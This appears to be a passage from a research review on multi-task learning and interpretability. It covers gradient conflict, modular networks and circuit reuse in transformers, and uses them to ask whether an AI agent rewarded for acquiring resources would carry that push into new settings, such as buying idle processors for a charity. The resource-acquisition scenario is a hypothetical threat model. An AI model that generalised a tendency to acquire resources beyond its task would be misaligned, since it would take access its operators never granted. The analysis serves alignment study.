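In the example, the trading gradient becomes (4, 2) + 1.2 · (−2, 1) = (1.6, 3.2), and the strategy gradient becomes (−2, 1) + 0.3 · (4, 2) = (−0.8, 1.6). Their sum is (0.8, 4.8). The gain is now 12.8 for trading and 3.2 for strategy. The two contexts need the weight on cheapness to move in opposite directions, and it grows less than half as much as before. Raising the weight on low stocks helps in both contexts, and that weight grows faster than before.

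Yu and colleagues think that conflict between gradients is harmful when it occurs with two other conditions: one gradient is much larger than the other, and the curvature is high, meaning that the gradients change quickly as the weights move. They call this combination the tragic triad. Under these conditions, a step helps the task with the large gradient less than expected and damages the other task more than expected. They don't think conflict is harmful by itself, since the plain sum of the gradients still points towards a better total.

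"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. One network trained with PCGrad learned all of a set of ten tasks and about 70% of a set of fifty, while a shared network trained without it learned less than half of either set. Training a separate agent for each task eventually matched PCGrad's success rates but took about 2 million more samples for the ten tasks and 15 million more for the fifty.

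PCGrad has a weaker theoretical basis than these results might suggest. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. It adds that PCGrad depends on the random order of the projections, which suggests that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may not always be right.

### Ray interference

Reinforcement learning can make conflict worse, because the agent's own behaviour determines what data it learns from. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked this out for a very small problem with two contexts and two actions, in which the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. In terms of the running example, the right action is to acquire in the trading game and to leave the bait alone in the strategy game. Let J₁ be the probability of acting correctly in trading and J₂ the probability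 in strategy:

J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃) and J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

Here σ is the function that squeezes a score into a probability. θ₁ and θ₂ are local to their contexts, and θ₃ is a general push to acquire, which helps in trading and hurts in strategy. The cosine between the two gradients is always −0.5. Under the policy gradient, the probabilities change at the rates

dJ₁/dt = 2 · J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁) · J₂(1 − J₂)

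dJ₂/dt = 2 · J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁) · J₂(1 − J₂)

Both equations subtract the same term, which comes from θ₃. Suppose the agent acts correctly half the time in trading but only 10% of the time in strategy. The table compares the policy gradient with supervised training.

| Training method | Rate of change in trading | Rate of change in strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | +0.103 | −0.006 |
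| Supervised | +0.025 | +0.117 |

Supervised training makes the largest updates in the context where the agent is worst. The policy gradient does the reverse, because an agent that seldom leaves the bait alone seldom earns the reward for doing so. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region, where learning in one context undoes progress in the other. Once the agent has nearly mastered trading, the trading gradient fades and the agent can start learning strategy, but from a worse position than before, so total performance plateaus. When performance in the two contexts, J₁ and J₂, adds up to 1, the total improves at the rate 2 · J₁²(1 − J₁)². This is 0.125 when both are 0.5 and about 0.0002 when they are 0.99 and 0.01, roughly 640 times slower.

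The plateaus depend on both a shared parameter and data that the current policy generates. They largely disappeared when Schaul and colleagues trained a separate network for each context, or when the agent chose its training actions at random. With eight contexts, the agent tended to learn the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. In larger problems, an agent may also spend most of its time in situations where it already earns reward, which would strengthen the effect. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that many deep reinforcement learning systems show no such plateaus, perhaps because common engineering techniques happen to prevent them.

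If training stopped on a plateau, the agent would keep the general push. θ₃ changes at the rate J₁(1 − J₁) − J₂(1 − J₂), so it rises while trading dominates and falls only when the agent learns to leave the bait. An agent could therefore have a broad tendency to acquire for much of its training and lose it late, as it learns the exceptions.

### Sharing and separation in robot control

Engineers have tried to avoid conflict by building some separation into the network. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization*, divided each layer of the policy network into modules and added a second network that routes signals between them. Each module in the next layer receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all the modules in the current one, and the routing network sets the weights based on the task and the current situation. The training signal passes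 through these weights, so the agent learns which modules to reuse for which task. Tasks with similar structure, such as opening and closing a drawer, ended up with similar routes. On fifty Meta-World tasks, this design succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 35.5% for a shared network that had no routing but a separate output layer, or head, for each task. A version that had to choose a single module at each layer succeeded 22.9% of the time.

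In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Context-based Representations*, Sodhani, Zhang and Pineau (2021) gave the agent a written description of each task. Their system, CARE, has a small set of encoders that each represent the situation differently, and the description determines how much weight each encoder gets. They compared several designs, with ten training runs for each.

| Design | Success on 10 tasks | Success on 50 tasks |
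|---|---|---|
| One shared network | 49% | 36% |
| Shared network with separate heads | 61% | 45% |
| PCGrad | 72% | 50% |
| Soft modularisation | 73% | 50% |
| CARE | 84% | 54% |
| One agent per task | 90% | 74% |

The repeated runs mattered because an earlier publication had reported 88% for separate heads on ten tasks from a single run. Full separation did best here, and among the networks that shared anything, those that could share selectively did better than those that shared everything. But sharing had an advantage that the table does not show, since separate agents would have had nothing to transfer to new tasks. When Sodhani and colleagues trained CARE on eight tasks and tested it on two new ones, opening a drawer and opening a window, it succeeded 30% of the time without further training.

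Much of the apparent benefit of modular designs may have come from their size. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) widened a plain shared network with separate heads until it had as many weights as three specialised designs, including soft modularisation, and it matched or beat all of them. Yang and colleagues had found that a plain network with 4.2 times as many weights as theirs still did worse, but McLean and colleagues used the same training settings for every design and left out the extra loss terms that some designs normally include.

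Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, trained networks with up to a billion weights on robot control and Atari games. Gradients conflicted less often as they enlarged the critic, the part of the agent that estimates how much reward an action will bring. Using a learned vector to tell the network which task it faced worked better than separate heads at every size. On a set of 20 humanoid-robot tasks, one agent trained on all 20 needed about half as much experience as the best single-task agents, the opposite of the result in the last row of the table. New tasks were also easier to learn from a multi-task agent's weights than from scratch, and the benefit grew with the number of tasks in the original training.

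Modules are still useful, however. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes an agent that learns to predict the consequences of its actions and divides the prediction among expert modules. It reached 74.5% on the fifty Meta-World tasks from camera images after 300,000 steps per task, and adding experts improved it more than enlarging other parts did.

Overall, the best results have come from large networks that share most of their weights and receive a signal identifying the current task. But success rates are not enough to determine how these networks store learned behavior. Gradients from different tasks could conflict less often in a larger network because it learns features that suit every task, or because it has room for separate units for each task.

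### Conflict when language models learn from reward

Some combinations of tasks also conflict in language models. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion weights on mathematics, rewarding correct answers, and on open-ended chat, where another model scored the replies. The gradients from the two tasks often conflicted. A model trained on 90% mathematics and 10% chat did worse at mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone. Training on chat first and mathematics second sharply reduced the model's chat ability. One cause seems to be that mathematics training makes a model's outputs more predictable while chat training makes them more varied.

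Cai and colleagues then applied PCGrad separately to each module of the network (each attention block and each block of ordinary neurons). Averaged over all their tests, scores rose from 25.9 to 30.2 for one model and from 40.4 to 44.9 for the other. Applying PCGrad to the whole gradient at once did nearly as well, with 30.1 and 44.2, so working module by module added little with two tasks. With three tasks, it had a larger advantage (32.6 against 30.3).

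Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, found almost no conflict between mathematics, science, logic and coding under reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on one task after another. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on logic puzzles from 31% to 9% by the end, while reinforcement learning raised it to 43%. The total weight changes from reinforcement on different tasks were nearly orthogonal, with cosines around 0.00001, compared with 0.1 or more for supervised training. When the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each task and added up the weight changes, the combined model kept about 94% of the single-task models' performance. Leaving out the science update lowered its science score by 10.5 points and barely affected the other tasks.

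Their explanation starts from how GRPO computes advantages. The advantages of a group of attempts at the same problem add up to zero, so whatever the attempts have in common cancels out of the gradient. Only the differences between good and bad attempts remain, and these are small because the same model wrote all the attempts. If these differences are independent across tasks, they will be almost orthogonal in a space with millions of dimensions. But a shared heuristic would violate that independence. If checking one's work separated good attempts from bad ones in both mathematics and coding, the two gradients should have a common component.

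In the same experiments, reinforcement on one task improved accuracy on the other three by 2.3 points on average, about a third of the 6.8-point gain on the trained task. This transfer counts against reading the near-zero cosines as evidence for context-specific copies. In the model with fixed features, updates with a cosine that small would transfer almost nothing. But a shared pathway can run through many weights, and two tasks can each strengthen it by changing different ones.

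Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-weight model in turn on coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing. Its mathematics score reached 66.5 after the mathematics stage and fell to 57.7 by the end, even though the gradients for mathematics and question answering, measured in a separate run on mixed data, had a cosine near zero. In models trained on a single task, any two tasks shared less than about a third of their most-changed neurons. But mathematics and question answering shared about two thirds of their most active neurons, so a change made for one task could affect the other.

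The direction of the changes helped explain which tasks hurt each other. In the neurons that coding and mathematics training both changed most, the changes pointed the same way, and training on coding helped mathematics. For mathematics and question answering, the changes pointed in opposite directions in layers 3 to 6 and in the same direction in layers 14 to 21. The conflict was therefore limited to certain layers, and the positive and negative parts nearly cancelled in the overall cosine. A short return to mathematics training brought the score back to 66.0, so little of the mathematical skill was permanently lost.

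Whether two tasks conflict seems to depend on how much the rewarded behaviours differ. Zhu and colleagues trained separately on four tasks with checkable answers, and adding the updates together worked. Cai and colleagues combined mathematics with chat, and the average of two separately trained models scored lower than a model trained on the mixture (31.4 against 40.4). None of these studies examined a heuristic such as acquiring resources, and all trained models that had already learned most of their features.

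### What small networks build for many tasks

Researchers can inspect each unit in a small network to see which tasks share it. Much of this work comes from neuroscience and uses recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another and can therefore hold information over time. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Task Representations in Neural Networks Trained to Perform Many Cognitive Tasks*, trained one such network on 20 laboratory tasks that involve remembering, comparing and responding to stimuli. An extra input told the network which task to do. The units formed clusters, each active in a group of tasks that needed the same sub-skill. Three of the tasks required a response in the direction opposite to the stimulus, and one cluster served all three. Switching it off ruined performance on them but hardly affected the tasks that required a response towards the stimulus,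 where reversing the direction would be wrong.

*Flexible Multitask Computation in Recurrent Networks Utilizes Shared Dynamical Motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) found recurring patterns in how the activity of recurrent networks trained on many tasks changes over time. One such pattern is a ring of stable states that can hold a direction in memory. Tasks that required remembering a direction reused the same ring, and the network could learn a new task quickly by recombining patterns it already had. When units could only have positive activity, these patterns corresponded to clusters of units. The networks therefore shared sub-skills across tasks.

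In *Abstract Representations Emerge Naturally in Neural Networks Trained to Perform Multiple Tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) found that networks that learned several tasks on the same inputs developed abstract representations, under both supervised and reinforcement learning. They call a representation of a variable abstract if a readout that learned the variable in one set of situations also works in others. A general detector for cheap resources would need to be this type of feature. In later work on tasks whose rules depend on context, they found that networks could instead form separate groups of units for different contexts, but only when the inputs had few dimensions.

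Networks can also keep conflicting tasks apart without using separate units. In *Orthogonal Representations for Robust Context-Dependent Task Performance in Brains and Neural Networks* (2022), Flesch and colleagues trained networks to judge pictures of trees by leafiness in one context and by number of branches in the other. Networks in the rich regime compressed the property that was irrelevant in each context and placed the two tasks on planes at right angles, so a readout along one plane is unaffected by activity in the other. Networks in the lazy regime mixed both properties in many dimensions, which was faster to learn but less robust to noise.

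### Gates that the network learns for itself

In the pathway races described earlier, the experimenters decided which gates opened in which context. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, by Sandbrink and colleagues, lets the network learn its gates along with its weights. With two modules, its output is

y = (g₁ · W₁ + g₂ · W₂) · x

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and g₁ and g₂ are gates. The gates learn faster than the weights, cannot go below zero and cannot grow without limit.

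With these constraints, each module came to specialise in one of the network's tasks. Updates to the gates and the weights depend on the same error. A gate's update is proportional to how well its module's output matches that error, and the update to a module's weights is proportional to its gate. Suppose a period of trading begins and W₁ happens to suit trading slightly better. Then g₁ rises and g₂ falls. The closed gate protects W₂ from change, so W₂ keeps whatever it has learned about strategy, while W₁ becomes better at trading. When trading returns, the modules differ more and the gates move sooner. Sandbrink and colleagues call this a virtuous cycle.

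The cycle depends on the order of training. They report that the gates switch faster when training presents each task in longer blocks, and as training goes on. The update rules suggest why block length matters. If training alternates between trading and strategy at every step, the error reverses before the gates have moved far. Both gates then stay half open and both modules learn the average of the two contexts, which is no response when the contexts call for opposite ones. Longer blocks give the gates time to settle. The network can then also combine the modules to handle mixtures of tasks it knows. The analysis covers linear networks, with one extension to a non-linear network that switches between two tasks.

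Training in blocks does not help every network. In a language model without fast gates of this kind, it can cause forgetting, as when Cai and colleagues' model lost chat ability during mathematics training. A network that receives a task label with every input, like the one trained on 20 cognitive tasks, can separate the tasks even when training mixes them.

### One concept, opposite actions

The contexts in the running example reward different actions, but in all of them the agent could benefit from knowing whether a resource is cheap. Undefended mines are cheap in both versions of the strategy game, and the agent needs to recognise them whether it should occupy them or stay away. To see what training does in this case, let u be the weight that builds the feature for cheap resources and v the readout, with an input of 1, so that the output is v · u. The correct output is 1 in trading and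 −1 in strategy. In each context, the gradient for u is the error times v, and the gradient for v is the error times u. Take u = 1.

| Arrangement | Gradient for u from trading | Gradient for u from strategy | Gradients for the readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common readout, v = 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.5 and −1.5, on the same weight |
| Separate readouts, v₁ = 0.5 and v₂ = −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.5 and −0.5, on different weights |

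When the contexts share a readout, they conflict at both layers, and the strategy game weakens the concept itself. Separate readouts remove the conflict, and both contexts then strengthen the concept, even the one in which the agent must avoid what the concept detects. Conflict over actions therefore favours a shared concept with a separate readout for each context. An agent with this structure would have a trained push to buy in the charity's office only if the office activated one of its existing readouts.

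This prediction applies only to training that contains real conflict. In the original three contexts, acquiring cheap resources is always right, so nothing would split a shared "acquire" signal, even though the agent's final commands differ. Turner's argument is stronger for such training than for training in which a good share of the tasks punish needless acquisition, for instance by charging the agent for processors it leaves idle.

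The tasks that punish acquiring the resource must also look different from the others. If the agent can tell them apart only by how easy the resource is to get or how useful it is, training will refine the general rule for when to acquire it, and that rule will apply in every context. Separate readouts need a cue that identifies the context, such as a game's screen or the wording of a task.

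## How transformers reuse parts, and where they must duplicate them

Separate readouts, shared concepts and suppressing pathways are easy to diagram for a network with one or two layers. Language models are transformers with dozens of layers, a design that makes some kinds of sharing easy and others impossible.

### Layers, heads and one running stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back:

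new activity = old activity + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. If an agent has read that processors are half price and is now deciding what to do, a head can fetch the price from several words back. The neurons then act on each position separately, and each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the activity at that position. After the last layer, the model turns the activity at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

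Since all layers write to the same residual stream, any later part of the network can use what an earlier part wrote. A bargain detector in layer 5 could feed both a buying circuit in layer 9 and a report-writing circuit in layer 14. But information only moves forward, so layer 5 cannot use a result from layer 12. Because of this, and because each layer has its own weights, a network that needs the same operation at two depths has to store it twice.

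Suppose the agent's bargain detector sits in layer 5 and compares a price with the usual price. In the strategy game, the agent must first work out from the rival's position that a mine is undefended, which takes until layer 12, after the detector has run. To treat the mine as a bargain, the network needs a second detector in a later layer, and reward for buying cheap goods won't necessarily strengthen that one. A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid this problem, because it reads its own words back in at the first layer, where the layer 5 detector can still use them.

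Researchers have found both reuse and duplication in trained transformers, but none of the experiments described here links a circuit to training on reward. Most of the models were trained only to predict text. A few were also fine-tuned into assistants, but researchers can't tell which stage of training produced a circuit by examining only the finished model.

### The same heads for names and colours

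*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares how GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI language model, handles two tasks that look unrelated. In the names task, the text mentions Matthew and Robert, then stops just before naming the person Robert gives a ring to, and the model should continue with "Matthew". In the colours task, the text lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one.

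They ran the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, replaced one attention head's output in one run with its output from the other, and measured how much the answer changed. After finding the heads that affect the answer directly, they worked backwards to the heads that feed into those.

| Step | Names task | Colours task |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a repeated word | Duplicate-detecting heads | Mostly the same heads |
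| Signal the choice | Three "inhibition" heads mark the name to ignore | Three other heads pass on which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | "Mover" heads copy the remaining name | Mostly the same heads copy a colour |
| Push down a wrong answer | One "negative mover" head | The same head, nearly idle |

The most important 2% of heads for either task came to 32 heads, and 25 of them (78%) belonged to both circuits. But the circuit that a smaller GPT-2 uses to pick a number greater than a given one, which other researchers had found, shares essentially no heads with the names circuit.

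GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always named one of the three listed colours. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When they forced those heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the researchers specified which colours were wrong and the negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Adjusting the inhibition heads alone was more informative. It raised accuracy to 81.5% and made the mover heads pay less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit.

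The model may fail to use its inhibition heads because of the order of its layers. The heads that pass on which object the question is about are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. Merullo and colleagues speculate that this information is incomplete when the inhibition heads run, and that deeper networks may contain redundant heads for the same job.

The two tasks share a procedure for picking one item from a list and copying it. An agent could use these heads to pick an option in all three of its games without developing any tendency to pick the option that acquires more.

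Later work has found that reuse is partial. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that the names circuit survives changes of wording but gains extra connections, and warns against assuming that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting. Its own experiment selected attention heads on a symbolic task and tested them on a version in ordinary language. The heads had some effect there, but both versions ended in a yes or no, so the two might share only the step that produces the answer.

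### One addition feature in many settings

An attention head is a large component that can serve several purposes. Anthropic (2025) developed a finer-grained method called circuit tracing, which identifies the features that contribute to a model's output on a given prompt and graphs how they interact. Its researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's production models, and published the results in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

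To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one route and worked out the last digit along another. The last digit came from a feature that works like one entry in a memorised addition table: it is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5.

The same feature was active in texts that do not look like sums:

- In a table of astronomical observations, earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest began at minute 6. The feature was active where the model predicted an end at minute 45.
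- In a financial table, the costs rose by a fixed amount from row to row.
- In a list of references, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that handles two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

In each case, other features first had to detect that the text called for addition and find the numbers. The shared part is in the middle of the path, after these more specific parts.

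How the model uses the sum also depends on the context. When a line of code contains (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing 9, but cues that more steps follow make it use the 9 to compute 27 instead. The addition features have a default link to the output, which other features can override, whereas a shared concept with local readouts has no link to action in a new context. An acquisition circuit with a default link would push the agent to buy processors in the charity's office unless something there activated the overriding features.

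Claude also declines some questions by default. Features that promote an answer such as "I apologize" are active in any conversation with a user, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model apologised when asked which sport the unknown Michael Batkin plays, and answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers boosted the familiar-name features in the Batkin question, the model named a sport, seemingly at random. A general tendency with a single suppressing pathway for its exceptions has a relatively small weight penalty. The identified circuit is incomplete, though. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions needed unusually strong changes.

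### Shared in the middle, separate at the ends

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for "opposite" and "small" were active in all three languages, while other features tracked the language and selected the word. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. They had to set the new features to about six times their normal strength, which weakens the result.

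The amount of sharing depends on whether one counts all active features or only the more influential ones. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 (74%) were active in all three languages, but only 10 (37%) appeared in all three graphs after the researchers removed the less influential features. The lower figure is more relevant to Turner's argument because a feature can be active without affecting the answer.

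To check beyond single prompts, the researchers compared the features active in paragraphs and in their translations. Features overlapped most in the middle layers and little in the early and late ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, most noticeably for languages with different alphabets. The weight penalty should produce this layout, because contexts with separate inputs and outputs can save weight only by sharing the middle layers. English was still the default output, and the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words.

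### Facts stored twice

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, showed that a network's depth can force it to keep two copies of a fact. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts, 20 about each of 2,000 entities. The networks also had to combine facts without writing down the intermediate step, as one combines "Barack's wife is Michelle" with "Michelle was born in 1964" to work out when Barack's wife was born.

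The researchers showed the network all 40,000 single facts, but drew the combined examples from only 95% of them, about seven for each fact. They used the other 5% to test whether the network could combine facts it had seen only individually.

Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, but the network then got at most 9.2% of new combinations right. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right. Even after 2 million steps, it never succeeded on combinations of the held-back facts, although it had learned each of those facts.

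The trained circuit explains the failure. The lower layers look up the first fact and write "Michelle" into the residual stream at layer 5. The upper layers then look up Michelle's birth year, so that fact must be stored in the upper layers as well as the lower ones. Training adds the upper copy only for facts that serve as the second step in some training example, so the held-back facts have no upper copy.

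Two copies still take less storage than memorising every answer. With these numbers, the circuit with two copies stores at most 80,000 items, while memorising means storing about 314,000 (40,000 single facts and 274,000 combinations). Memorising takes less storage only when there is less than about one combined example per fact. Stronger weight decay made the model switch from memorising to the general circuit sooner, as Varma and colleagues' account of grokking predicts. But the speed of the switch depended on the ratio of combined to single facts and hardly at all on the amount of data. Wang and colleagues present this as a correction to explanations based on a critical amount of data.

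The network needs no second copy if it can look up both facts at the same time. Wang and colleagues tested this with comparisons, such as which of two people is younger. The network retrieved both ages together in its lower layers and compared them in higher layers. It stored each fact once and answered correctly even for held-back facts. When the task was to combine facts, a version of the network that shared weights across layers did better on the held-back facts, which supports the explanation.

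Each copy serves one stage of a computation, so a habit can fail to carry over even within one context. An agent rewarded for acting on bargains it can see at once might not act on bargains it has to infer, because those require a detector in a later layer that was never trained. The networks studied were small and trained on artificial data. Pretraining exposes large language models to many facts in both roles, but Wang and colleagues point to evidence that these models also perform the first step of such a chain more reliably than the second.

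### Arithmetic from many partial rules

A network may also have no single circuit for what looks like one skill. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four pretrained models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) solve short problems such as 226 − 68. They identified the parts that matter by replacing some of the models' activity with activity from other problems. In the smaller Llama 3, the resulting circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance. A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, and neurons in the upper half of the network raise the scores of plausible answers.

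About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of them, were enough for the model to do arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues compared each of the 3,200 most important neurons for an operator with a list of simple patterns and could match 91% to at least one. One neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond when one operand falls within a certain range. The answer to 226 − 68 comes from several neurons that each add a little to the score of 158 and together make it the highest. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

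Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator mattered only for that operator, and the other 55% or so also mattered for at least one other. In this report's terms, this is partial overlap with mixed selectivity. The finding is compatible with Anthropic's addition feature, since a rule about last digits can be used in sums, tables and references while covering only a small part of addition.

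A tendency to acquire things could have the same structure. One neuron might respond to low prices, another to idle capacity and a third to approaching deadlines when stocks are low, with each adding a little to the score for acquiring. Training in three games would strengthen all of them without producing a general detector. In the charity's office, where the cloud account shows a low price and idle processors, the first two would be active, and the agent would have a weakened push to buy. There would then be no yes-or-no answer to whether the circuit is shared, and the strength of the push in a new context would depend on how many of the partial rules applied.

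### Is there one signal for a wrong answer?

Truth is an abstract property that matters in every kind of task. Earlier researchers had proposed that language models represent it in a universal way. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, using four models and ten datasets covering trivia, maths, reasoning, film reviews and gender bias. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model's answer was wrong.

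The probes worked well within a task, particularly when they read the activity at the exact words of the answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on maths for one model, compared with at most 0.75 and 0.71 for methods based on the model's output probabilities. But a probe trained on one task did better than the output probabilities on another only when the two tasks needed similar skills, such as factual recall. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

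However, a probe is a trained readout, so it can miss an existing general signal. If wrong maths answers produce both a general error signal and a stronger signal specific to maths, a probe trained on maths will rely mostly on the specific one. In the earlier model with fixed features, when the local cue is three times as strong as the general cue, a readout trained in one context gets only 10% of its output from the general cue. A probe trained on many tasks at once would be a fairer test of whether the general signal exists.

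Later studies leave the question open. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested two open models on more realistic true and false statements. They confirmed the earlier findings in part, but had difficulty extending them to text the models had generated. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found that the source of the signal depends on how well a model has learned a fact, not on the fact's subject. For well-learned facts, often about popular people and things, the signal depends on information flowing from the question to the answer, while for obscure facts it comes from patterns in the answer itself. A detector trained mostly on well-known facts could therefore fail on obscure ones in the same subject.

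### The count depends on the tool

Researchers need a way to count features before they can say whether a network has one feature for cheap resources or three. Many individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and Anthropic (2023) judged that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding. Researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

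Researchers choose how many entries the dictionary has, and their choice affects what they find. Cheap goods, idle processors and undefended mines may share one entry in a small dictionary but have separate entries in a larger one.

A sparse dictionary can also hide a general feature that the network uses. Suppose the network represents every bargain as a general direction g plus a direction specific to the game, s₁, s₂ or s₃. A dictionary could list these four directions separately and need two active entries for each bargain, or it could list the three sums g + s₁, g + s₂ and g + s₃ and need only one. Training rewards the dictionary for using few active entries, so it favours the three sums. Researchers would then see three context-specific features, even if the next layer reads only g and treats all bargains alike. A dictionary may also make the reverse error, using one entry for two properties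 that nearly always occur together.

Interventions avoid part of this problem. If researchers remove what the three entries have in common and the agent stops acquiring things in all three games, the network was using a shared component, even though the dictionary listed three entries. Counting entries calls for the same caution in crosscoders, which are dictionaries fitted to a model before and after further training.

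### The return to single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. He estimated that about 90% of these units had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. An earlier project he had started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

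Cammarata trained versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, and in larger ones it split into neurons for specific cars. Raventós and colleagues found that larger transformers needed more task variety before they learned a general rule, which may be another sign that extra capacity favours specific detectors. Cammarata also describes neurons that broaden during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron for cheap goods might similarly come to respond to cheap processors, which would be another way for Turner's local reactions to become general.

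His colleagues then published measurements of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single dominant function, though some had several unrelated ones. Short written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, when compared with random text.

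Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, with the same limit of 2.9% on the rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron is readable, then, a single decision in a large model can involve a great many of them, and ablating one is unlikely to reveal how the model stores a heuristic.

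Neurons may still be good units for tracing circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features, and they built a method for tracing circuits through neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic), examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to unrelated subjects but has a consistent output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

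The same distinction applies to acquisition. A neuron might be active for cheap goods, idle processors and undefended mines, and add "acquire" each time. Its inputs would seem unrelated, but the neuron would still promote the same action in all three games. Whether it also responded to the charity's half-price processors would depend on what activates it.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network. A network that needs one bargain detector in layer 5 and another above layer 12 can therefore have both write the same direction into the residual stream. Any later readout of that direction would serve both detectors, so if reward strengthened the readout after a visible bargain, it would also strengthen the response to an inferred one. The network can therefore share one tendency to act even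 when it has to duplicate the detectors.

Researchers who agree on all the measurements may still disagree about whether such a neuron is one feature. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria in current use for deciding whether a unit has a single meaning, and shows that they can conflict. A unit might have to be active on a coherent set of inputs, detect one concept reliably, have a short description, play one causal role, or resist being split into smaller parts. The acquisition neuron plays one causal role but could fail the test of coherent inputs. Causal role is the criterion that matters for Turner's argument, because his conclusion is about what the circuit makes the agent do.

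That role is easier to test with neurons because researchers do not have to train a dictionary first. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that adding neurons' output vectors steers a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

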